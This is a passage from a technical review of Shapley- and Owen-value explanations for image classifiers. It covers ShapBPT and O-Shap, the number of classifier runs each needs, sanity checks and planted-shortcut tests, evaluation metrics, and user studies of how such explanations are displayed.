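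The colour term matters most. In a test on 100 pictures, removing it reduced the best overlap between the explanations and the marked objects by 24 percent, compared with 4 percent for the perimeter term. This reliance on colour gives ShapBPT a weakness that superpixels share. Its tree doesn't label regions as "ear" or "dog", so a pale ear in front of snow may join the snow near the bottom of the tree, and the program can then separate them only by splitting that small region.

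### Splitting the regions that matter

ShapBPT then works down the tree. It divides the whole picture into its two largest regions, estimates how much each contributes, and splits the one that contributes most. It repeats this until it reaches its limit on classifier runs. It then divides each remaining region's value equally among its pixels, which produces a pixel map made of patches of uniform value.

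This automates the manual step of splitting the top segment, and it can miss the same things, such as a region whose evidence for and against the class cancels out, or a small identification code inside a large background region.

The splitting rule differs between the main text and the appendix, so anyone reimplementing the method will need to check it. In the main text, the method splits the region with the largest total contribution, but the pseudo-code in the appendix orders regions by their weight in the average. Since every split halves that weight, the pseudo-code would explore the tree level by level, regardless of the classifier's scores.

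### The Owen value

ShapBPT divides credit using the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced it in 1977. Calculating a player's Owen value uses only combinations of players in which each other group is either entirely present or entirely absent.

Let Q be the part of the picture that is already visible and T the region whose credit we are dividing. If T splits into T₁ and T₂, and pixel i belongs to T₁, then

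Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

In other words, the formula looks at T₁ once with its sibling T₂ visible and once with it hidden, and takes the average. It applies the same rule to the children of T₁, and so on. For a region that the program doesn't split any further, the formula becomes

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)] / |T|

where |T| is the number of pixels in T.

The husky example shows the calculation with three segments. The tree first separates the dog from the snow, then splits the dog into head and body. The class scores are the same as in the Shapley calculation.

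1. With the snow hidden, the head adds 0.60 before the body and 0.16 after it, an average of 0.38.
2. With the snow visible, the head adds 0.64 before the body and 0.32 after it, an average of 0.48.
3. The head's Owen value is the average of 0.38 and 0.48, which is 0.43.

The same steps give 0.31 for the body. The snow adds 0.10 when the dog is hidden and 0.26 when the dog is visible, so its Owen value is 0.18. ShapBPT would then spread these segment totals over the pixels.

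The Shapley values of 0.44, 0.32 and 0.16 are averages over six orders, including "head, snow, body" and "body, snow, head". The Owen value leaves out those two orders because the snow is added when only part of the dog is visible. The snow contributed 0.14 and 0.10 in them, less than its average, so leaving them out raises its value.

Other groupings give other values:

| Grouping | Head | Body | Snow |
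|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley values) | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Head with body | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Head with snow | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Body with snow | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Every row adds up to 0.92. The differences are small here, but an explanation that uses Owen values should still show the groups, because they affect the result.

With ordinary Shapley values, splitting one segment can reduce the credit given to others. In the example with the collar, splitting the husky's head into halves cut the collar's Shapley value from 0.45 to 0.30. If the two halves form a group, each gets an Owen value of 0.225 and the collar keeps its 0.45. Splitting a segment inside its group never changes the group's total, so a method that keeps splitting regions can divide the head further without taking credit away from the rest of the picture.

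#### The number of classifier runs

Owen values are also much cheaper because the formula skips most combinations. Let a(d) be the number of runs needed to split every region of a balanced tree down to depth d. The first split takes two runs, one for each child alone. Each child must then go through the same process twice, with its sibling visible and hidden, so there are four smaller problems:

a(d) = 4 × a(d − 1) + 2, with a(0) = 0

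The solution is

a(d) = ⅔ × (4ᵈ − 1)

Rashid and colleagues print 4ᵈ⁻¹ in this formula, which would mean that the first split needs no runs. The correct version gives 2 runs at depth one and 10 at depth two, which matches the recurrence. The mistake doesn't affect their conclusion that the number of runs grows in proportion to 4ᵈ.

The table adds the two runs for the empty and the complete picture:

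| Depth | Regions | Runs for Owen values | Runs for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 44 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 684 | about 4.3 billion |

The number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions instead of doubling with each added region. A limit of 1,000 runs is enough to divide the whole picture evenly into 32 regions but not into 64, which would take 2,732. To show finer detail, ShapBPT has to leave unimportant regions whole and use most of its runs in one part of the tree. A tree that separates the object from its surroundings in its first few cuts is therefore far more useful than one that needs ten.

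### Does following colour help?

The Partition Explainer, part of the widely used SHAP package, applies the same Owen calculation to rectangles, halving each one along its longer side regardless of the image's content. Comparing it with ShapBPT at the same budget is a much cleaner test than EAC's comparison with KernelSHAP, because only the regions differ.

Rashid and colleagues ran this comparison in seven automated experiments, with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. They measured insertion, deletion and overlap with marked regions, scoring overlap both at the best cut-off and as an average over all cut-offs.

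| Task | Pictures | How ShapBPT did |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 574 | At or near the top on every score, but rectangles were slightly better on insertion |
| ImageNet, artificial linear model | 574 | Better than rectangles at every budget |
| ImageNet, Swin vision transformer | 621 | Best on every score |
| COCO, object detector | 274 | Better than rectangles on most scores |
| Face attributes, small convolutional network | 400 | Strong results, especially on overlap |
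| Defects in hazelnuts, anomaly detector | 280 | Clearly ahead, especially on best overlap |
| ImageNet, ViT-Base vision transformer | 593 | Clearly ahead of rectangles |

Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT ranked first, and its version with only 100 runs beat most of the competing methods. On ResNet-50, however, rectangles gave a slightly better insertion score and a worse deletion score, so using regions that follow colours doesn't always identify the most useful evidence first.

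The overlap scores need more careful interpretation because they reward maps that match the object even when the classifier relied on the background. They can therefore favour a method that tends to outline objects. Rashid and colleagues argue that there is no bias because every method faces the same conditions, but equal conditions don't rule out this advantage. The same problem affects their remark that ShapBPT's maps for the Swin transformer were clearer than those of other methods, which gave more importance to the background, because the classifier may really have relied on the background.

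The artificial model avoids this objection because its score is the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the object is the right answer by definition. When Rashid and colleagues raised the budget from 100 to 2,000 runs in steps of 100, rectangles needed far more runs to match ShapBPT, which shows that the tree finds an object's outline efficiently. But the model has no interactions between regions, so it can't test how well the Owen value handles duplicated or conflicting evidence.

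The comparison with LIME is weaker. For most of the experiments, Rashid and colleagues set the number of LIME segments to a fifth of the budget, such as 200 segments for 1,000 runs, so there were always five runs per segment. By the earlier estimate for LIME, an average segment's share of the score would then be only about a fifth of its sampling error. LIME with 20 or 30 segments would have been a stronger competitor.

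### Grouping regions by their class scores

O-Shap, the 2026 method of Zhou and colleagues, also computes Owen values but builds its tree from the classifier's scores instead of from colours alone. It uses an edge detector to find small regions enclosed by sharp changes in brightness. It then shows the classifier one region at a time, fills the rest with a mean value, and merges neighbours whose class scores are similar. Their difference is

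difference = |score of region 1 alone − score of region 2 alone|

For the husky, the difference is |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.10 between head and body, and |0.50 − 0.10| = 0.40 between body and snow. O-Shap would therefore merge the head and body first, which leads to the Owen values of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.18. In another picture, it might also merge a dog's eye with a bright sign next to it if each gave the same score alone.

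Zhou and colleagues want the tree to be consistent, so that if a small region alone is enough for the classifier to recognise a dog, every larger region containing it is enough too. Their proof that the merging rule guarantees this assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores, which isn't true of neural networks. The husky's head and body score 0.60 and 0.50 alone but 0.66 together, while their average is 0.55. Adding a distracting object can also push the score below that of either part. The rule may often produce consistent trees, but it doesn't guarantee them.

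On ImageNet pictures with marked objects, O-Shap had the best average overlap, at 0.34, compared with 0.28 for ordinary SHAP and 0.22 for h-Shap. h-Shap is another method that splits a picture into rectangles, but Rashid and colleagues left it out of their tests because it handles only yes-or-no answers, not graded scores. On a score based on boxes around the objects, O-Shap got 0.47, below SHAP at 0.61 and h-Shap at 0.49. Zhou and colleagues also list a test that changes the picture and tracks the classifier's response, but their results table doesn't include it, so the reported results mainly show how well the maps match objects.

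h-Shap was the fastest of the three by far, taking 0.48 seconds per picture on ResNet-50 against 2.52 for O-Shap and 3.65 for SHAP. Zhou and colleagues say that SHAP's time grows exponentially with the number of pixels, while O-Shap's grows much more slowly. Their measurements show something else. From pictures of 32 by 32 pixels to pictures of 256 by 256, SHAP's time rose from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds, or 2.6 times, and O-Shap's rose from 0.32 to 3.19, or ten times. O-Shap was faster at every size they tried, but its lead shrank. An exact Shapley calculation would grow exponentially, so the SHAP program they timed must have used an approximation.

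#### Can every pixel in an important patch get zero?

Zhou and colleagues justify the Owen value partly by claiming that the null-player axiom gives zero to pixels that matter only as a group. But the effects of revealing a patch pixel by pixel add up to the effect of the whole patch, so they can't all be zero.

Suppose a patch of two pixels raises the classifier's score by 0.40. If either pixel is enough by itself, the first one revealed adds 0.40 and the second adds nothing. If both are required, the first adds nothing and the second adds 0.40. Either way, each pixel comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.20.

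The argument is wrong because a pixel that has no effect while its neighbours are visible may still have one in another context. A pixel is a null player only if it has no effect in any context. A real null player would still get a value of zero after a switch to Owen values, because Zhou and colleagues' own formula averages the same kind of contributions, all of which are zero for that pixel.

### Putting object masks into a tree

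ShapBPT can split its regions wherever the classifier's score requires it, but the regions have no names, while EAC's masks are easy to name but fixed. A tree of object masks would combine the two advantages. A dog, for example, could be split into its head and body, and the head into its eyes and ears. Rashid and colleagues explain that SAM's raw output doesn't fit the Owen formula because the masks can overlap and aren't arranged in a hierarchy. They suggest painting the masks onto the picture from largest to smallest to remove the overlaps, then merging neighbouring regions into a tree. DSEG-LIME already arranges SAM's masks in a tree, but calculates the weights with LIME.

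Such a tree wouldn't be binary, since a dog may split into a head, a body, legs and a tail. The appendix to ShapBPT includes a version of the Owen formula that allows any number of children and treats the children of each region as players in a small Shapley calculation.

This would also solve EAC's cost problem without a surrogate. Suppose we arrange 20 masks in four groups of five, such as the parts of the dog and the parts of the background. The groups have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. For each group, there are 8 combinations of the other three groups and 30 ways to show some but not all of its five masks, so the total is

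16 + 4 × 8 × 30 = 976 pictures

At 100 pictures a second, computing the exact Owen values would take about ten seconds, compared with almost three hours for the exact Shapley values of the same 20 masks. Splitting the top-ranked mask into three parts would then add six new combinations of those parts, each of which must be tested with every combination of the other groups and of the other masks in the same group. This would require 16 × 8 × 6 = 768 more pictures and leave the other masks' values unchanged.

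## Checking whether the explanation is true of the model

Suppose we segment the husky photograph with SAM but replace the Shapley values for the head, body and snow with random numbers. The result would still look like careful work, whereas a pixel map filled with random numbers would look like static. The head would have a clean outline with a number next to it, and one time in three it would get the highest number, as most people expect the head to.

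Segment explanations need checking more than noisy maps do. Their outlines come from the segmenter, which works independently of the classifier, so they are equally sharp whether the attributions are right or wrong. Human approval doesn't show that the attributions are right either. Knab and colleagues found that participants strongly preferred object-shaped explanations, but they acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not match how the model works.

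### Insertion and deletion when units differ in size

Researchers usually check an explanation with insertion and deletion scores, but both depend on the size of the segments. Suppose a dog fills half of a picture. SAM returns one mask for the dog and nine small segments for the background. Another explanation uses ten equal superpixels, five of them on the dog. Both explanations rank the dog above the background. The class score starts at zero, rises by 0.18 with each fifth of the dog that is revealed, and doesn't change when background is added.

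The insertion score then depends on how we draw the curve:

| How the curve is drawn | Dog as one mask | Dog as five superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| Against the number of units revealed | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Against area, with straight lines between measurements | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Against area, keeping the old score until a unit is complete | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Against area, counting the new score for the whole unit | 0.90 | 0.72 |

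The mask scores better than the superpixels in the first row, the same in the second, worse in the third and better in the fourth, although the two explanations agree about the picture. It scores better in the first row because revealing half the photograph counts as one step out of ten. Deletion has the same problem. When deletion is counted by units, the mask scores 0.045 and the superpixels 0.225, where lower is better.

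Weighting by area doesn't solve the problem, as the last row shows. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses that formula, which does little harm when every method orders the same regions but favours large units when the regions differ.

A fair comparison uses equal revealed area and the same fill. The mask covers 50 percent of the picture, so the pixel or superpixel method should also reveal its top 50 percent. Here both reach 0.90. The mask gives no result for areas below 50 percent. If a pixel map reaches 0.90 with only 10 percent visible, it provides detail that the mask lacks, and the comparison should include that result.

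Matching the number of segments also takes care. *SUPERVISE* (2026), a benchmark for superpixel methods, reports that these methods often don't produce the number of superpixels requested, so it compares them at the number they actually produce. Deletion tests need finer steps when the evidence is very small. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, work with images so large that the relevant part may cover less than 0.01 percent of the image. An ordinary first deletion step can remove all of it, so they start with tiny steps and make them progressively larger.

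### Two controls that ignore the classifier

Danese and colleagues compared 13 perturbation methods with two maps that have nothing to do with the classifier: random numbers, and a blob that is brightest in the middle of the picture. These are some of the results, with insertion and deletion measured on ResNet-50:

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Share in the correct quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.352 | 0.152 | 0.250 |
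| Centre blob | 0.576 | 0.194 | 0.250 |
| h-Shap | 0.513 | 0.332 | 0.797 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.645 | 0.142 | 0.846 |
| RISE | 0.736 | 0.130 | 0.280 |

The centered blob beats h-Shap on insertion, presumably because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Random numbers beat h-Shap and three other methods on deletion, probably because scattered holes ruin a photograph faster than one solid hole does, regardless of how good the explanation is. Insertion and deletion scores are therefore hard to interpret without these two controls for comparison.

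The last column comes from a different test. It joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measures how much of the positive attribution for a class falls in that class's own quarter. h-Shap does well, but RISE, which had the highest insertion score, does barely better than random numbers.

Even irrelevant pixels get positive values in a RISE map, and these add up over three wrong quarters, so I don't think this result means that RISE highlights the wrong place. On photographs of industrial defects, Danese and colleagues found that RISE was among the best methods at ranking defect pixels above their surroundings (0.923, where 0.5 is chance). But its values were useless as shares of the total, since only 2.1 percent of its attribution fell inside the box around the defect, against 1.9 percent for random numbers.

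The grid has a weakness of its own, since the network could take evidence for "husky" from snow in the photograph next door.

### Randomising the classifier's weights

If an explanation describes what a classifier has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and comparing the explanations from before and after. The weights are randomised all together, one layer at a time, or cumulatively across more and more layers. A second test retrains the network on shuffled labels.

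According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two well-known methods that trace signals back through the network, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the weights or the training data. An edge detector would also produce sensible-looking output that has no connection with the classifier's decision.

With segments, we have to compare the Shapley values rather than the pictures. SAM draws the same outlines whatever the classifier's weights are, so two segment maps can look much alike even if their attributions are unrelated. The choice of similarity measure matters too. Suppose randomising the classifier's weights changes the husky's Shapley values from 0.44, 0.32 and 0.16 to 0.010, 0.012 and 0.011. Cosine similarity, which ignores overall size and equals 1 for identical proportions, is still 0.92, but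 the rank correlation is −0.5 and the sum of the values has fallen from 0.92 to 0.033. A display that rescales every map to its own maximum would hide this drop.

In real networks too, cosine similarity can stay high after randomisation even when the ranking of patches changes. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, but its rank correlation became negative, and its top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth about as much as expected by chance. RISE also kept a cosine similarity close to 1.

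Other measures can mislead in the opposite direction. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and found that one method's rank correlation stayed at about 1.00, while its structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, fell to around 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits structural similarity, citing earlier evidence that such scores can stay misleadingly high because some of the picture's structure survives randomisation. For a handful of segments, the rank order and the raw total are most useful to compare.

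Explanations that show only a few segments will also sometimes agree by chance. Two random rankings of the same three segments match exactly one time in six. If each explanation shows three segments out of 21, two random choices share at least one segment 39 percent of the time. One photograph is therefore weak evidence, and the test needs about a hundred.

Shapley values should pass this test easily, because an exact calculation uses only the classifier's scores, so the values are unlikely to stay the same if the classifier changes. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which introduced h-Shap, every method compared passed on artificial pictures. The test is more useful for catching other faults, such as a surrogate that ignores its training data or a program that loads saved results by mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not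 sufficient.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method fails a sanity check depends on the pictures and the task. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, any map that highlights anything will highlight the object. Guided backpropagation passed when the paper tested it on pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

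### Planting a shortcut

A stronger check is to train a classifier whose correct explanation we already know. We can add a small green square to every husky picture in the training set and to no others. After training, we paste the square onto photographs of cats. If the classifier classifies them as huskies, it has learned to rely on the square, and an explanation should attribute those predictions to the square.

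A segment method can fail here in two ways. If the square has no segment of its own, its credit goes to the grass around it, as happened with the identification codes on scanned documents, and better segmentation fixes this. If the square has its own segment but still gets a low value, that points to a problem with the fill, the sampling or the arithmetic.

Danese and colleagues trained small networks to detect a checkerboard placed among other patterned squares. Their method, which repeatedly splits the regions that affect the score, put its highest value on the checkerboard at least 99.5 percent of the time, even in pictures 8,192 pixels wide. With a similar number of classifier runs, RISE did so 25 percent of the time at that size. The cells of its random masks grow with the picture, so in large pictures the checkerboard fills only a small part of one cell.

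People are most likely to skip the step of pasting the mark onto other pictures, but the test is worth little without it. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures where objects in the centre and at the edge both carried information about the label. The network reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that ignored the centre would have been correct, but a test based on how the pictures were designed would have counted it as wrong.

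A test with a planted shortcut can show that a method finds this kind of shortcut in this kind of network. But planting the shortcut changes the classifier, so the original classifier still needs its own checks.

### Networks with known answers

AttributionLab avoids the uncertainty of training because Zhang and colleagues set every weight by hand. Its main network classifies a picture by the colour that covers the most pixels. The early layers detect exact colours, outputting 1 for one combination of red, green and blue and 0 for anything else. Later layers count the detected pixels, and each count becomes a logit. Converting the logits to probabilities makes each colour's score depend on the other colours' counts, so a red pixel raises the score for "red" and a blue pixel lowers it. Every relevant pixel therefore has a known sign and importance.

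DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. It passed the test when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs, but failed when they scored the positive or the negative pixels alone. This is a serious fault because one of the main things readers learn from a Shapley value is whether a region helped or hurt. An exact calculation over a few segments need not have the same fault.

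AttributionLab can also evaluate the tests used to rank attribution methods. On the unpredictable network, insertion's ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. Deletion's ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with the true ranking, and Sensitivity-N's had the highest, at 0.65. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether their summed attributions match the change in the score.

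The same idea works well for segments and costs little. Here it is for the husky, using the scores from the Shapley calculation:

| Hidden segments | Sum of Shapley values | Actual fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Body | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Snow | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Head and body | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Head and snow | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Body and snow | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The correlation is 0.85. These Shapley values are exact, so the correlation falls short of 1 because the segments interact, mainly through the overlap between head and body. A much lower correlation would mean that one number per segment is a poor summary of the classifier on this picture, even if the Shapley values are exact.

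Zhang and colleagues present AttributionLab as a way to find attribution methods that fail. Passing its tests is less informative than failing them, because its networks, whose weights are set by hand to count coloured pixels, differ greatly from a network trained on photographs.

#### FunnyBirds

FunnyBirds, the collection of computer-generated birds, is closer to real classification. Its network is a ResNet-50 trained to tell 50 kinds of bird apart. The test covers the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Removing one of these parts leaves no grey patch that could affect the network's output.

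Elisha and colleagues report two scores besides correctness (the rank agreement). Completeness measures whether an explanation covers the important parts, and contrastivity measures whether it distinguishes between classes.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The methods differ most on contrastivity, which ordinary insertion and deletion don't measure. But ConEx used the FunnyBirds benchmark's own five parts as its concepts, so it started with the correct segmentation. The benchmark can show whether a method divides credit properly among good segments, but not whether SAM would have found those segments in a photograph.

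### Overlap with a human outline

An explanation's overlap with a human-drawn outline of the object measures how plausible the explanation is. If a classifier used the snow in a photo of a dog, a false explanation that credits the dog would still score close to the maximum.

Object masks make the problem worse because the overlap score then mostly measures the segmenter's quality. A good SAM mask of the dog closely matches the human outline, regardless of which part of the image the classifier used. If the segments are dog, snow and sky, picking the top one at random gives a high overlap a third of the time.

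In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha and colleagues separate localisation scores from faithfulness scores. Danese and colleagues note that a marked region need not contain all the evidence the classifier used. Their centre blob is again a good control. On the industrial defects, it scored 0.688 for ranking marked pixels above their surroundings, ahead of LIME at 0.656 and h-Shap at 0.652.

Overlap measures faithfulness when we know that the classifier uses the outlined object, as with a hand-built network or a shortcut confirmed by pasting it into other images. High accuracy isn't enough to establish this, because a classifier can label every husky correctly without using the pixels that show the dog.

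### Searching directly for the best score

Some recent methods skip attribution and search for the regions that give the best insertion score. A greedy search tries each region alone, keeps the best, then tries each remaining region alongside it, and so on. For 64 regions this takes 2,080 trials. The number of classifier runs is about twice that if each trial also tests the picture with the chosen regions hidden. PhaseWin cuts the number by more than half in many tests by discarding unpromising regions early. TRACE, Gu and colleagues' method of sampling whole sets of regions, can give the greedy search a better starting point. On one large vision model, starting from TRACE's result raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868.

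In the husky example, with three equal steps, the Shapley order (head, body, snow) has an insertion score of 0.57. A search that optimises insertion would choose head, snow, body and get 0.60, because the head and snow together score 0.74. So a ranking can beat even exact Shapley values on insertion. The search's order is worse on deletion, however, at 0.52 against 0.39. The published results show the same trade-off on ResNet-101, where starting from TRACE improved insertion from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened deletion from 0.130 to 0.142.

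A high score shows that these regions, with this fill, are enough to make the classifier score the class highly, which is all anyone needs to know for some purposes. It doesn't show that the classifier relied on those regions when it saw the whole picture. Gu and colleagues also searched pictures that the model had misclassified when everything was visible. With the best sets of regions, the model gave the correct class an average score of 0.82.

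Searching also makes flukes more likely, because there are about 151 billion ways to choose 10 regions out of 64, and some of them may score highly for reasons unrelated to the object, as the optimised pixel masks did. A good control is to run the same search for a class that isn't in the picture. If it finds ten patches of husky that score 0.80 for "teapot", then 0.80 for "husky" means very little. Another control is to hide the regions it found and search again. If a second set scores just as well, the first was only one of several possible answers.

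If a method optimises a score, that score isn't independent evidence for the method, so it needs to be evaluated with a test it wasn't optimised for. This also applies to *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025), which generates formulas for heat maps by optimising them against the evaluation measures.

The theory behind greedy search is weaker than it looks, too. The standard guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to a large set than to a smaller one inside it. PhaseWin's paper shows that the usual search objective can't have this property except in trivial cases. The objective is

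F(S) = v(S) + v(all) − v(everything except S)

Adding the husky's head raises F by 0.92, whether it is added to an empty set or to the body and snow. In general, adding a region to a set has the same effect as adding it to the other regions that set leaves out. The left-out set shrinks as the set grows, so a region's gain can't always shrink with set size, and it can avoid ever growing only if every region adds a fixed amount. The replacement guarantee assumes that evidence accumulates as regions appear, which is not true with distractors such as the fire in front of the stove.

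### What attributions cannot establish

Even exact Shapley values don't determine how a classifier will respond when a segment is hidden. A second classifier in which the head always adds 0.44, the body 0.32 and the snow 0.16, whatever else is visible, would have the same Shapley values as our husky classifier. Hiding the snow lowers the original classifier's output to 0.66, but would lower the second's to 0.76. If the cut-off for answering "husky" is 0.70, only the original changes its answer, and nobody could tell that from the Shapley values alone.

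*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general limit on methods whose attributions, like Shapley values, add up to the total and are additive across models. Such a method can assign a feature the same attribution in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in that feature, so someone trying to tell the models apart from that attribution alone can do no better than guess.

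Attributions don't have to be used alone. With three segments, the full table of eight scores immediately shows the difference between the two husky classifiers. Any summary leaves something out, so the theorem doesn't justify giving up attributions, but it is a good reason to publish the full table as well, or at least to test the particular change a reader cares about.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose every husky in the training set wears the same red collar. One training run may produce a classifier that relies on the head, and another may produce an equally accurate one that relies on the collar. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two classifiers, a stable ranking has to stay the same, and a complete ranking has to place either the head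 or the collar higher. The proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it.

This result matters a lot to someone who wants to say what "the data" shows, or who retrains a classifier every month and expects the explanations to stay the same. It matters much less to someone explaining one fixed classifier, who can give up stability across training runs. Another option is to report a tie between head and collar, which means giving up a complete ranking.

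### A checklist

The easiest checks come first. Anyone who can run the classifier can do the first five, while the last two require access to its weights or the ability to train a similar one.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Add up the Shapley values and compare the total with the full score minus the fill's score. | The totals differ, so the program has a bug or the estimate needs more samples. |
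| 2. Hide the top segment, then repeat with a second fill. | The score barely moves because other segments duplicate the evidence, or the ranking changes with the fill. |
| 3. Hide random sets of segments and compare each fall with the sum of their values. | The sums don't track the falls, so single numbers describe this picture badly. |
| 4. Shuffle the values among the segments, and try a centre blob. | The real explanation scores no better than these controls. |
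| 5. Compare with a pixel map at equal revealed area and with the same fill. | The segments' lead disappears, or the pixel map needs far less area because a segment is too coarse. |
| 6. Randomise the weights and recompute the values on about a hundred pictures. | The segments keep their order more often than chance predicts, or the raw total hardly changes. |
| 7. Plant a small mark, confirm by pasting that the classifier uses it, and explain the result. | The mark has no segment of its own, or it has one and ranks low. |

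## Showing the explanation and testing whether people understand the model

Correct Shapley values can still mislead a reader if the display is poor. Whoever prepares the explanation has to choose how many segments to show, how to colour and name them, and what to do with the rest of the picture.

### Drawing the values

EAC's cut-outs of the top-ranked masks leave out anything that lowered the score. When Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on a network that detects brown hair and eyeglasses in faces, they coloured regions that raised the score red and regions that lowered it blue. A black-haired person's hair, for example, lowers the "brown hair" score, so it is shown in blue.

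A short table next to the picture can show the amounts too. Suppose SAM divides a street scene with a husky into 12 segments:

| Segment | Effect on the husky score |
|---|---|
| Starting score, with everything grey | 0.05 |
| Head | +0.42 |
| Body | +0.24 |
| Snow | +0.15 |
| Street sign | −0.08 |
| Other segments that raised the score | +0.17 |
| Other segments that lowered the score | −0.05 |
| **Score of the full picture** | **0.90** |

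The first and last rows let a reader check the sum. The remainder has two rows because a single total can hide large contributions that cancel out. For example, a remainder of +0.01 might consist of +0.20 and −0.19. If the remainder is larger than the top segment, the evidence is spread over the picture and a short list is misleading.

Colouring whole segments can also mislead because segments differ in size. In the earlier example, the head had a Shapley value of 0.44 and the snow 0.16. Suppose the head covers 3,000 pixels and the snow 30,000. If the strength of the colour shows each segment's total value, the snow is paler but fills ten times the area, so readers may notice it first. If each value is spread evenly over the segment's pixels, as in ShapBPT, the head's colour is 27.5 times as strong as the snow's, although its value is only 2.75 times as large. Printing the value on each segment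 avoids both distortions.

Names help readers apply what they have learned to other pictures, since the outline of one dog's head is no use on another photograph. But a name can imply more than the evidence supports, as "yellow beak" did, so plain nouns are safer. Keeping the outline visible lets readers notice when a name is wrong.

The coloured area should also be exactly the area that the program hid. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't follow this rule. It looks for boxes in the picture that switch off one of the network's important internal features when blurred, then colours only the foreground object inside those boxes. Geng and colleagues didn't test the coloured part by itself, because the feature may depend on the object's outline or surroundings. A reader who sees a neatly coloured fox's ear could easily think that they had tested the ear alone.

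Some displays add content that the classifier never used. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) turn explanations into line drawings and report that people interpreted these faster than heat maps. Their program adjusts the strokes to resemble both the photograph and the predicted label, so a face classified as "surprised" will tend to get a surprised-looking sketch, whatever the classifier relied on. They acknowledge that the sketches are rationalisations rather than a view of the network's workings.

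### How many segments can people use?

The best evidence on how many items an explanation should show comes from a study of concepts rather than segments. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), 125 people recruited online looked at photographs of scenes. One group had a list of 8 concepts, such as "bed", another had 16 and a third had 32. They ticked the concepts they could see, and a program used the ticks to compute a score for each of four possible classes. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead.

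| Explanation | Concepts correctly spotted | Median time per picture | Correct prediction of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | none to spot | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows the class that scored highest given the participant's ticks. The study used only pictures for which ticking the concepts correctly would give the model's answer, so mistakes in spotting concepts account for the whole drop from 100 percent to about 64 percent. The 4.8-point lead over example pictures is too small to rely on, since its standard error is about 7 points if the groups were equal in size.

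Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often each one matched the model's answer. Most (82 percent) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 percent chose 64. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* recommends using fewer than 32 concepts.

A segment display removes the hardest part of that task by marking each segment on the picture. But it adds signed numbers of different sizes, which the participants didn't have to weigh. *UFO* (2023), a method for balancing how understandable an explanation is against how faithful it is, assumes that people reason more easily about whether a bed is present than about a 0.74 probability of one. The same probably applies to Shapley values, so two decimal places are enough. Fewer than ten segments is a reasonable starting point and keeps the exact calculation fast, but none of these studies has established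 the best number.

### Which explanations do people prefer?

Sun and colleagues tested EAC with six graduate students in relevant fields. They took 100 pictures each from ImageNet and COCO and made eight explanations of every picture. For each picture, three of the students chose the explanation they found most understandable. At least two of them agreed on 184 of the 200 pictures, or 92 percent. If they had chosen at random, at least two would have agreed on only about a third of the pictures.

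| Method | Pictures won, out of 184 |
|---|---|
| EAC | 137 |
| DeepLIFT | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 8 |
| GradSHAP | 6 |
| Feature ablation | 6 |
| LIME | 3 |
| GradSHAP with pixels merged into patches | 2 |

EAC won 74.5 percent of these pictures, and DeepLIFT, the runner-up, won 7.1 percent. The paper's text reports only seven wins for the runner-up, but that figure covers COCO alone.

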